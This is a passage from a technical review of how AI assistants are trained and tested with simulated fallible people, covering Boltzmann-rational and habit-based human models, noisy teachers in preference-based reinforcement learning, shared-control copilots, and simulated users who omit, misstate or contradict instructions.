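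They also simulated a driver merging into another lane and varied how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way regardless of this preference, so watching them removed almost none of the uncertainty about it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching this driver removed about half of the uncertainty.

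Random errors in a person's choices can reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. If one option is worth θ and the other is worth 0, a rational person always chooses the first, whether θ is 1 or 2. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses it 73 per cent of the time if θ = 1 and 88 per cent if θ = 2, so enough observations reveal θ. However, the observer has to know β, because a person with θ = 2 and β = 0.5 also chooses it 73 per cent of the time.

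The benefit depends on having the right model of the person. When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality and the person had a different bias, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. The model doesn't have to be exact, though. An observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

All the people in these experiments were simulated, and the rational ones only pursued their goals. A real person could also explain or demonstrate what they want, which might reveal more than any bias. An assistant trained with biased principals can learn to infer their goals from their mistakes, but it will draw the wrong conclusions if real people have different biases.

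### Habits that last

To account for the walker who repeats the same mistake, Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that a person can expect from following policy π. The simulated person draws one policy at the start and keeps to it. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person who draws a policy with a flaw will show the same flaw again and again.

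In a simplified version of the walking example, 88 per cent of people have a habit of taking the better route, 12 per cent have a habit of taking the worse one, and everyone follows their habit nine days out of ten. An observer who knows this first estimates a 20 per cent chance that a person will take the worse route. The observer raises that estimate to 54 per cent after seeing the person take it once, and to 90 per cent after seeing them take it four days in a row.

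There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that takes the state and a string of random numbers as input. Each string produces a different policy. The training uses no human data and favours policies that earn a high reward and differ from one another. They tested the network on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, the cooking game from the earlier experiments. From the moves so far in each game, it predicted people's next moves almost as well as a network trained on human recordings. A Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing, partly because people in this game mostly stand still. With those moments removed, it did better but still worse than the two networks.

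Agents that practised with these policies also cooked better than agents that practised with a Boltzmann partner, but the test partner was a network that imitates people rather than a person. Agents that could remember their partner's earlier moves did about as well as agents that couldn't. If the benefit came from adapting to each partner's habits, memory should have helped. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train.

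The method makes simulated people consistent, but it doesn't identify the mistakes people typically make. Two habits that carry the same penalty are about equally likely to appear, even if real people have only one of them. A designer needs human data to find out which habits people have.

### Joining imitation to planning

Behaviour cloning can pick up mistakes that nobody has written a formula for, but the resulting network often performs worse than the people it imitates. A small error can put the network in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another error. Planning can help it recover from these errors.

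A method from 2022 called piKL adds a search to the imitation network. The search simulates possible futures, and at each point it next tries the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · π₀(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the action's value, and π₀(a | s) is the probability that the imitation network assigns to that action. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, and N(s) is the number of times it has tried any action in that state. The second term steers the search towards actions that people take, and it shrinks as the search tries them. Increasing c keeps the simulated person closer to the recordings and further from their best play.

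Planning can make a model more human-like as well as more competent. In the chess study by Jacob and colleagues, a network trained only to imitate people predicted 42.1 per cent of their moves. Adding a fixed amount of search raised the figure to 43.6 per cent.

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, combine the two in the opposite order. They first train a network by self-play until it plays *Overcooked* nearly perfectly in many different kitchens, then train it further on human games. Because the network can already play well, the scarce human data is needed only for learning how people fall short. To measure the results precisely, they use a simulated person, partly fitted to real play, instead of real players.

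The network trained by ordinary behaviour cloning never delivered a soup in any of the five test kitchens, while the networks that started from self-play did. Yet the two approaches had almost the same cross-entropy, the usual measure of how well a model predicts actions. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took, so lower is better. The simulated person waited in more than half of all time steps, and the cloned network achieved its good score mainly by predicting "wait" too often.

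Yang and colleagues then trained agents to cook with each human model and tested them with the simulated person. The agents that practised with the improved models did best in almost all the kitchens, though sometimes only narrowly. The agent that practised with the ordinary imitation network did worse than an agent trained by self-play. Learning from human data therefore does not always produce a better practice partner, and designers should check whether a human model can do the task, in addition to how accurately it predicts people's behaviour.

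### Eight human models in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several of these approaches when they built their Minecraft assistant. In their game, only the principal sees a blueprint of a house. Both the principal and the assistant receive +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each wrong one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the assistant has to work out the design from what the principal builds.

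They made eight human models. Two learned to maximize the reward without any human data. One of these used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a bonus for randomness that makes the result roughly Boltzmann-rational. The other used AlphaZero, which combines learning with search. Three more models learned to imitate people, one from recordings of people building alone, one from recordings of people building with a human assistant, and one from both sets. The last three each added piKL's search to one of these imitation models.

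The table shows each model's cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone, and how much of the house it completed by itself.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | Completed after 3 minutes | Completed after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation, alone | 2.11 | 8% | 58% |
| Imitation, with assistant | 2.13 | 10% | 71% |
| Imitation, combined | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
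| piKL, alone | 2.18 | 25% | 82% |
| piKL, with assistant | 2.25 | 26% | 92% |
| piKL, combined | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The two models without human data build much faster than people do and predict people's actions very badly. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a cross-entropy of 12.23 means the PPO model typically assigned the person's actual action a probability of about 1 in 200,000. The combined imitation model predicts best, typically assigning that action a probability of about 15 per cent, but it builds too slowly and leaves more than a quarter of the house unfinished. The combined piKL model predicts almost as well and builds at nearly the same pace as people.

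This match depends on the setting *c*. At *c* = 10, the combined piKL model completed 39 per cent of the house in three minutes, which is too fast. At *c* = 50, it predicted slightly better but completed only 65 per cent in ten minutes, while people completed 80 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues chose *c* = 30 as a compromise.

Memory also helped the combined imitation model, whose cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13 without it. A model with memory of earlier moves can adjust to the skill and habits of the person it is predicting, which fits the argument for modelling people as consistent.

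A model that predicts people well isn't necessarily a good one to train an assistant with, so Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with piKL models did best, both in how much of the house the pair completed and in how much work they saved the simulated person. Those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst.

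This cross-test favours assistants that practised with a partner trained on the recordings. Six of the eight test partners learned from those same recordings, so such an assistant was likely to find most of the others familiar. This bias is partly justified, because those six also predict real people far better than the other two. But the recordings consist of only 18 building sessions by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before, so the cross-test can't show how well an assistant would cope with people who build very differently from those five.

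A study with 16 new people provides some evidence on this. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with the assistant that had practised with the combined piKL model, with an imitation baseline, and with an expert human player. The imitation baseline was first trained to predict a simulated builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, and then to copy the human expert.

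Participants rated the piKL-trained assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation baseline and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the piKL-trained assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when a person removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others.

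The assistant was therefore useful to people whose behaviour it had never seen. But the study did not include an assistant trained with the PPO or AlphaZero human model. The baseline differed in how the assistant learned, so its low rating is little evidence about the choice of human model. The evidence that a piKL partner produces a better assistant than a near-optimal partner comes only from simulation. The closest comparison with real people is still the *Overcooked* study by Carroll and colleagues, in which the agent trained with an imitation model outperformed the one trained by self-play.

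## Random errors against systematic ones: noisy teachers and noisy pilots

Researchers in two fields have long simulated fallible people by replacing some of their answers or actions with random ones. Those in one field train programs on the judgments of a teacher who compares examples of the program's behaviour, and those in the other build programs that help a pilot steer. Both groups have also tried errors that depend on the situation, so their results show how well random noise can stand in for systematic mistakes.

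### Learning from a teacher's comparisons

In preference-based reinforcement learning, the program starts without a reward. A teacher watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one, and a network learns a reward that accounts for the teacher's choices. The program then trains to maximise this reward, and the cycle repeats.

The Bradley–Terry formula connects the reward to the choices. If R̂₀ and R̂₁ are the total learned rewards in the two clips, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers clip 1 is

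P(1 ≻ 0) = exp(R̂₁) / (exp(R̂₀) + exp(R̂₁)).

This is Boltzmann rationality applied to a choice between two clips. With totals of 6 and 3, the formula gives the better clip a 95 per cent chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the network to lower its cross-entropy on the teacher's answers.

Researchers often replace human teachers with scripted ones, which answer according to a true reward that the program never sees. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines six of these scripted teachers.

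| Teacher | Rule |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, using the true reward |
| Mistaken | Answers like the oracle, but reverses the answer with probability ε = 0.1 |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Multiplies the reward from k steps before the end of the clip by 0.9ᵏ |

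Lee and colleagues tested two learning programs on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both programs learned fairly well from the oracle, the skipping teacher and the equal teacher. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, the skipping and equal teachers were even more useful than the oracle. The programs often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers, although the mistaken teacher got only one answer in ten wrong.

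Of the six, only the short-sighted teacher makes systematic mistakes. It gives the last ten steps of a 50-step clip about 65 per cent of the weight. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested this teacher with PEBBLE, one of the two programs from the benchmark. On a two-legged walking task, PEBBLE scored 763 with the short-sighted teacher and 877 with the oracle, but the choice of teacher made almost no difference with the four-legged robot or in a button-pressing task. A walking robot repeats the same movement, so the end of a clip probably looks much like the rest, and a teacher who judges mostly by the end will usually be right.

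### Two teachers who are wrong 20 per cent of the time

Suppose a teacher trains a cleaning robot by watching pairs of clips from a fixed camera. In each pair, the robot mops up a spill in one clip and leaves it in the other. The spill is visible in four-fifths of the pairs and hidden behind a counter in the rest.

One teacher always knows which clip is better but presses the wrong key at random 20 per cent of the time. If this teacher judges the same pair five times, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time, rising to 99 per cent with eleven judgments. The fitted reward also ranks the clips correctly. It gives the better clip a 0.8 probability of being preferred, which is a lead of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points.

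Another teacher never presses the wrong key but can't see behind the counter. When the spill is there, mopping looks like wasted time, so this teacher always prefers the clip where the robot leaves the spill. The overall error rate is again 20 per cent, but the errors fall on the same fifth of the pairs however many times the teacher judges them. More answers only increase the network's confidence that the robot should leave hidden spills, and the robot then practises leaving them. A second camera would help because it would give the teacher new information.

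A systematic error does lasting damage when the network can recognize the situations in which the teacher is wrong. But if the network's inputs don't show whether a spill is in view, it has to give all spills the same value. The correct answers outnumber the wrong ones by four to one, so it learns that mopping is better everywhere.

### Filtering out suspect answers

Cheng and colleagues designed RIME to catch wrong answers by comparing them with the reward network's own predictions. Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions, so an answer that contradicts the pattern may be a slip. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is simply −ln p for a definite answer that the network gave a probability of p. RIME trains on an answer if its divergence is below the threshold

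τ = −ln ρ + αρ + β_t s.

Here ρ is the largest loss among the answers that RIME kept at the previous update, α is 0.5, and s is the standard deviation of the divergences. The factor β_t falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter tolerates more disagreement at first. If the network gives an answer a probability below 1 in 1,000, RIME trains on the opposite answer. It ignores answers that fall between the two thresholds.

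The filter works well only if the network predicts well, and an untrained network predicts badly. RIME therefore trains the network before the first question, using a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

RIME works well against random errors. With 30 per cent of answers reversed, it succeeded in the button-pressing task 80 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for PEBBLE, the program it extends. In a hammering task the figures were 59 and 9 per cent. More answers also helped, as they do with the teacher who presses the wrong key. Doubling them from 10,000 to 20,000 raised success in the button-pressing task from 39 to 80 per cent.

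RIME's filter could make things worse with the teacher who can't see behind the counter. Once the network has learned to predict this teacher's wrong answers, the filter no longer flags them. If a more careful person then judged a few of the same pairs correctly, RIME might discard or reverse the correct answers.

Cheng and colleagues also recruited five students with no robotics background, who gave 100 judgments to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40 per cent of their answers disagreed with a reward that experts had written, yet RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one task, and the error rate doesn't show whether the students' errors were random. Some may have been on pairs so similar that the answer hardly mattered. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated errors closer to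 those of real people.

### Errors that depend on the clips

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) replaced the constant error rate with a function N(τ₁, τ₂), the probability that the teacher gives the wrong answer for a particular pair of clips. It compared eight such functions with uniform random errors, at overall error rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. The table shows RIME's mean final score in three simulated walking and running tasks when 30 per cent of answers were wrong.

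| Pairs that the teacher gets wrong | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Clips with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Clips that look similar after a network compresses them | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Clips with very different motor forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs on which the reward network is least certain | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar movements, network uncertain | 369 | 295 | 156 |
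| Similar after compression, network uncertain | 267 | 433 | 150 |
| Different forces, network uncertain | 338 | 403 | 130 |
| Pairs on which the network already favours the wrong answer | 550 | 408 | 85 |

Across all four error rates, structured errors led to a lower score than random ones in 65 of 96 comparisons. The result depended heavily on the task. Structured errors led to the lower score in 30 of 32 comparisons for the cheetah, 24 of 32 for the quadruped, and 11 of 32 for the walker. In three robot-arm tasks, structured errors were worse in about four-fifths of the comparisons. Each score is an average of only five runs, which often differed by more than 100 points, so many individual differences could be due to chance.

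Some of the gaps are too large for that. With 40 per cent of the answers wrong in the cheetah task, RIME scored 309 when the errors were random and 2 when they fell on the pairs where the network was least certain. The filter can't catch errors on those pairs, because when the network gives each answer a probability of about one half, right and wrong answers both have a divergence of about 0.7.

Structured errors can also be easier to handle than random ones, so the error rate is a poor guide to how much damage a teacher will do. When the teacher erred on clips with very different motor forces, RIME scored 2,907 in the button-pressing task at a 40 per cent error rate, compared with 1,238 for random errors. Li and colleagues suggest that such errors are easy to recognize because they all share an obvious feature. In the walker task, errors on similar clips often did little harm. At a 40 per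 cent error rate, they left RIME with a score of 360, three times its score with random errors. Two similar clips usually earn similar rewards, so ranking them wrongly has little effect.

Li and colleagues conclude that programs without a filter beat RIME in most settings, but their final scores support this only narrowly. At least one of the three unfiltered programs they tested beat RIME in 45 of 84 comparisons with structured errors, but testing three programs gave three chances to beat RIME in each comparison. PEBBLE is the fairest single comparison because RIME builds on it, and it won 30 of the 84. 18 of those wins were on the cheetah task, where the filter did worse than no filter in most comparisons. When the errors fell on similar clips that the network was uncertain about, and 40 per cent of answers were wrong, PEBBLE scored 280 and RIME scored zero.

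A designer who knows what kind of mistake the teacher makes can do better. In the walker task, where the teacher made errors on similar clips, Li and colleagues gave RIME only the pairs least likely to be wrong. This consistently improved its scores when they also knew the overall error rate.

Li and colleagues also used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that can read images, as teachers that compared pictures of a cart balancing a pole. The smallest model was wrong 46 per cent of the time, almost as often as a coin toss, but the program that learned from it scored −201, against −2,237 with the same rate of random errors (closer to zero is better). Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical pictures, where they did little harm. The two larger models made far fewer mistakes, yet the programs they taught did worse than programs that learned from random errors at the same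 rates. Li and colleagues ran each larger model only once, so this reversal may not mean much.

In a football task, the models sometimes missed a ball partly hidden by the goal, much like the teacher who can't see behind the counter. Li and colleagues suggest that such errors resemble people's, but they didn't collect human judgments to compare them with.

### Noisy and laggy pilots

Shared control is closer to an assistant's situation, because the person is present and the program helps them act. A human pilot steers, and a copilot program adjusts the commands without being told the goal. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) used the game Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land between two flags that only the pilot can see. The copilot estimates the value of every possible command, rules out those much worse than the best, and carries out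 the remaining command closest to the pilot's.

They trained copilots with three simulated pilots. The laggy pilot is an expert that repeats its previous command with probability 0.85 at each step, so it holds a command for about 0.13 seconds on average. The noisy pilot is an expert that acts at random 30 per cent of the time. The sensor pilot makes a systematic mistake, because it ignores gravity and never fires the main engine. It always steers towards the landing site, so its commands still reveal the goal.

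Reddy and colleagues then tested each copilot with every pilot. The table shows how often the pair landed successfully in 100 attempts.

| Copilot practised with | Tested with laggy pilot | Tested with noisy pilot | Tested with sensor pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot that does nothing | 29% | 4% | 2% |
| Laggy pilot | 31% | 23% | 0% |
| Noisy pilot | 38% | 21% | 10% |
| Sensor pilot | 31% | 23% | 46% |

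Practice with the laggy or noisy pilot, whose errors were random, hardly prepared a copilot for the sensor pilot, whose errors were systematic. But the copilot that had practised with the sensor pilot helped the other two about as well as copilots that had practised with them. The exact figures may not be reliable, because the sensor pilot and its own copilot succeeded only 6 per cent of the time in another of the paper's experiments.

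Twelve people played the game, and every one landed more often and crashed less with a copilot than alone. But these copilots had not trained with any of the three simulated pilots. Reddy and colleagues first trained them without a pilot and then adjusted them to each person's play. The study therefore shows that a copilot can help people, but it does not show that training with laggy or noisy simulated pilots prepares a copilot to help them.

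Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the copilot in *To the Noise and Back* without simulated pilots. Citing Schaff and Walter's *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), they warn that a copilot trained with a badly modelled pilot may be incompatible with people. Their copilot learns only from recordings of an expert program. It adds random noise to the pilot's command, then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to turn the result into something the expert might have done. More noise makes the command more expert-like but preserves less of what the pilot wanted.

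They used laggy and noisy pilots only for testing, and also recruited 17 people. The table shows success rates in their version of Lunar Lander.

| Pilot | Alone | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 21% | 75% |
| Noisy | 21% | 68% |
| People | 2% | 32% |

The copilot helped people a great deal, but with its help they still succeeded less than half as often as the simulated pilots, partly because they were much worse pilots to begin with. Corrupting more of the simulated pilots' commands could lower their success rate. But they would still be experts whenever they weren't lagging or acting at random, whereas a beginner may not know how to slow a falling spacecraft at all. In a simpler task with a real robot arm, the copilot raised people's success rate from 89 to 100 per cent.

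Researchers still use randomly corrupted experts. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) tested its copilot with noisy and laggy pilots as well as eight people. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) instead builds its simulated pilot from a small set of human demonstrations, which may include failures. The pilot looks for recorded situations like the current one and replays a short run of the person's commands from there, with small random changes. If people made the same mistake whenever they approached a target too fast, this pilot can make it in the same circumstances.

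### From flawed teachers to flawed principals

A program that learns from a teacher's comparisons gets its goal only from them, so the teacher's systematic mistakes can change what the program tries to achieve. An assistant that practises with a simulated principal can be scored on the principal's hidden goal instead of the principal's approval, so it can train on systematic mistakes without learning to share them.

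Random noise remains a poor substitute for systematic error in both cases, because training with it can teach the wrong remedy. Suppose the person watching the cleaning robot becomes its principal and, unable to see a spill behind the counter, tells it to stop wasting time there. If simulated principals gave wrong orders only at random, the robot could learn that asking for confirmation is enough. But a person who can't see the spill will confirm the order every time. Training the robot with principals who overlook hidden spills, and scoring it on whether the floor is clean, gives it a reason to learn to mention the spill.

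## Simulating a principal who misstates the goal or contradicts earlier instructions

A designer can make a simulated principal misstate its goal by starting from a complete, correct instruction and either deleting part of it, which produces an omission, or changing part of it, which produces a false statement. To make the principal contradict itself, the designer needs at least two instructions.

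### Leaving out part of the goal

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, used omissions to train an assistant that helps people create pictures. The assistant receives a short request, asks questions, and then writes a full description for an image generator. They prepared and ran each practice conversation as follows:

1. Take a complete specification, in this case a detailed description that a person had written of a photograph.
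2. Have a language model split it into separate details. Each detail gets a weight between 0 and 1 for its importance, and a yes-or-no check such as "Is the background a blue sky?"
3. Draw a number *k* between 1 and 15 and hide *k* details, picking important ones more often.
4. Have a language model rewrite the remaining details as a natural request of one to three sentences.
5. Let the assistant ask *k* questions. The simulated user can see the complete specification but answers only what the assistant asks, and states no preference where the specification is silent.
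6. Have the assistant write its final description, and have another model run the checks for the hidden details.

The score is the share of the hidden value that the assistant recovers:

u = Σ_{i∈H} w_i χ_i(y) / Σ_{i∈H} w_i.

Here H is the set of hidden details and w_i is the weight of detail i. The check χ_i(y) equals 1 if the final description y contains detail i and 0 if it doesn't.

For example, one request describes a yellow caution sign on a pole but leaves out eight details, whose weights add up to 5.4. An assistant that recovers only the horse and buggy on the sign (0.9), the sign's black outline (0.7) and the blue sky (0.7) scores 2.3/5.4, or 43 per cent. If every detail counted equally, it would score 3/8, or 38 per cent. M R and colleagues trained with equal weights and found that both versions of the score ranked their results in the same order.

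For each request, the assistant made 32 attempts, and training reinforced the ones that scored higher. A detail that the assistant can guess from the request raises all 32 scores about equally, so training mostly rewards good questions.

M R and colleagues used two simulated users. The patient one answered every question, while the impatient one could stop at any point and grew more likely to do so as the conversation went on. Both users told the truth. With the patient user, an untrained assistant recovered 28 per cent of the hidden details, and an assistant that had practised with this user recovered 78 per cent. When the assistants could not ask questions, they recovered 15 and 14 per cent respectively, so the improvement came from asking. Practice with the impatient user brought no clear advantage, even in tests with impatient users, where the assistant trained that way recovered 66 per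 cent and the one trained with the patient user recovered 69 per cent.

They therefore tested the patient-trained assistant with people. Each of 76 participants completed six rounds, half of them with the untrained assistant, for 456 conversations in all. In each round the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a picture like it, and answered as many questions as they wished, up to 15.

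| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the text's similarity to the reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |

The gains compare the final result with the participant's first request, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. Both gains were significantly larger with the trained assistant. The advantage was not significant in rounds where people answered at most one question, which again suggests that the questions produced it. M R and colleagues did not establish that a higher similarity score leaves people more satisfied, so it is hard to judge how much better the pictures looked.

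The assistant had practised only with a patient simulated user that never said anything false, and it still learned to ask people better questions. This is good evidence that a designer can teach this skill without simulating any errors other than omissions. Even the omissions were unrealistic. M R and colleagues chose which details to hide by weighted random draw, although they point out that people often leave out what seems obvious to them.

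However, the participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they had less opportunity than most principals to be wrong about what they wanted. The study also had no comparison assistant trained with mistaken users. Because every practice request lacked something, the assistant could not learn when no question was needed. When M R and colleagues let the trained assistants decide when to stop, they asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Teaching an assistant when to stop would probably require some complete requests and a penalty for each question.

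### When practice with omissions doesn't help

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result with customer-service and booking tasks. They replaced sentences in the simulated user's replies with the word "inaudible", each with a probability of up to 0.4. The user didn't know which sentences the agent had missed.

On retail tasks, an agent trained with clear users succeeded 53.9 per cent of the time with clear users and 41.2 per cent with muffled ones. An agent trained with muffled users did slightly worse with them, at 39.2 per cent. On booking tasks, the two agents did almost equally well with muffled users, at 74.6 and 74.8 per cent. Telling an agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a lost sentence, but hardly changed its success rate.

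This may be because the agents received a single reward for the whole conversation, so a turn that asked for a missing date earned the same credit as one that repeated a failed search. Bao and colleagues then had the agent write down, before every step, what the task required, what was missing and how it was filling the gap. This let them compare turns from different attempts that had reached the same situation. On booking tasks with muffled users, the smaller of their two models succeeded 76.8 per cent of the time with this method and 72.0 per cent without it. Elsewhere in the study, three runs of a single configuration differed by up to 6.1 points, so this 4.8-point gain may be due to chance.

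M R and colleagues gave credit for every recovered detail, which may be why practice helped their assistant more. But the lost sentences are also a poor model of human omissions. Sentences are lost at random, so repeating a question gets the answer through 60 per cent of the time, and the word "inaudible" marks where something is missing for the agent.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often supply missing details later without being asked. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested how 15 language models handle this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one per message.

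In one maths problem given to models in pieces, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60. The last piece adds that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before receiving it will get three hours, but the correct answer is five because eight snowballs melt every hour. Laban and Hayashi found that models often answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their first answer when new information arrives. Across six types of task, performance was 39 per cent lower on average when instructions came in pieces than when they came all at once.

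As a control, the researchers gave models all the pieces together in a list, to separate the effect of delay from that of rewording. Designers need this control because *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that when a system retrieves documents to answer a question, splitting the question into pieces can change which documents it finds, even if the meaning stays the same.

Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested current models and found that the loss had shrunk to 33 per cent. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent scores, based on 627 of these split instructions. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. These losses are in points, not percentages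 of the original score, so they are not directly comparable with the 33 per cent.

They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it, by replacing each with "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. It rose 22 points in tasks that involve calling software functions, but fell 13 points in programming tasks, where the earlier replies were apparently useful.

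These simulated users are all truthful and never change their minds. Laban expects larger losses with people who do. An assistant that does worse when a user only adds a fact will probably also do worse when a user retracts one, so it is sensible to start with a simulated principal that reveals details late before moving to one that contradicts itself.

### Reading a wrong instruction as evidence

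A principal may also state the wrong goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat a stated goal as evidence about the real one. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward that sends a robot to a target and favours dirt paths over grass, but she forgets that the robot might meet lava. The maps she had in mind contained no lava, so a reward that penalized it would have produced the same behaviour on them. Her choice of reward therefore gives no information about whether lava is safe.

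They assume that people choose instructions that would work well in the situation they have in mind. In the notation used for the traveller, this is

P(m | θ, s₀) ∝ exp(β V_θ(m, s₀)),

where s₀ is the situation the person imagines and V_θ(m, s₀) is how well things would turn out there, judged by the real goal θ, if the assistant obeyed message m. It is Boltzmann rationality applied to the choice of an instruction.

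Suppose 30 per cent of travellers must land by seven and the others care only about price. Both groups usually fly a route where every flight lands in the afternoon. On that route, obeying "the cheapest" is worth 10 to both groups and obeying "the earliest" is worth 7. With β = 1, both groups say "the cheapest" 95 per cent of the time, so hearing it leaves the probability that the traveller has a deadline at 30 per cent.

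Today, though, the cheapest flight lands on Saturday and is worth 0 to someone with a deadline. If the other values stay the same and the assistant assumes that travellers have today's flights in mind, it will put the probability of a deadline below 0.1 per cent and book the Saturday flight.

An assistant that is still unsure about the goal can act cautiously or ask a question. The robot in the paper acts cautiously: it considers a range of likely rewards and picks the path with the best worst case. In simulations, this usually kept it off the lava. But the same caution would keep it away from an unexpected pot of gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to be important. The traveller's assistant could play safe by booking the afternoon flight, but that costs €150 more than the Saturday one, and asking first would take little of the traveller's time.

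A designer can also use this model to generate mistakes:

1. Choose a real goal, such as landing by seven.
2. Choose a familiar situation where part of the goal doesn't matter, such as a route with only afternoon flights.
3. Find the instruction that works best there.
4. Have the simulated principal give that instruction in a situation where the neglected part does matter.

The resulting mistake is systematic, and the environment still contains the real goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that a designer's errors are independent of one another, and left systematic errors and studies with people to future work.

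### Literal people and teachers

An assistant should interpret a person's silence differently depending on whether the person is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares people who just pursue their goal with people who act to reveal it. Suppose a robot has to learn from a person's route whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

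Suppose the robot starts out thinking that grass is equally likely to be allowed or not, and then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, the probability that grass is allowed falls to one in three. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero, which is a serious error if the person was not trying to teach.

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where both players share the same reward, a robot that takes a teacher literally does at least as well as a robot that mistakes a literal person for a teacher. With a literal person, a robot that assumes literal behaviour does at least as well as any other robot, by definition. A teacher adapts to this robot, so they do at least as well together as the robot and a literal person would.

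They then used recordings of 60 people moving through grids of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. One group earned points only for their own moves, while the other also earned points for what a learner gained by watching them. The robot that assumed literal behaviour was better at inferring which colours were dangerous. It was better even with the people who were trying to teach, but that difference was not significant. One reason may be that only 70 per cent of those people behaved more like the model of a teacher than like the literal model.

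The experiment concerns movement on a grid, but the same danger exists in conversation. Simulated travellers who always mention their deadline are teachers in this sense, and an assistant that practises with them will wrongly take a literal traveller's silence to mean there is no deadline. An assistant that has practised with less forthcoming travellers may ask some people an unnecessary question, but that does much less harm than a missed appointment.

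The *Overcooked* experiments showed that a model can predict people well and still be a poor practice partner. Similarly, Milli and Dragan prove that one human model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring goals.

### People who reverse their own plans

Some contradictions come from the way people weigh the present against the future. Evans and colleagues model this with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of an outcome *d* days away by 1/(1 + kd). The constant *k* measures how impatient the person is.

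Suppose the traveller plans the trip on Monday, pays on Wednesday, and has to be in Lisbon on Friday. Arriving on time is worth €400 to them, and the afternoon flight costs €150 more than the Saturday one. With *k* = 1, the extra cost on Monday feels like 150/3 = €50 and the benefit like 400/5 = €80, so the traveller asks for the afternoon flight. On Wednesday the cost feels like the full €150 and the benefit like 400/3 = €133, so the traveller demands the cheapest fare.

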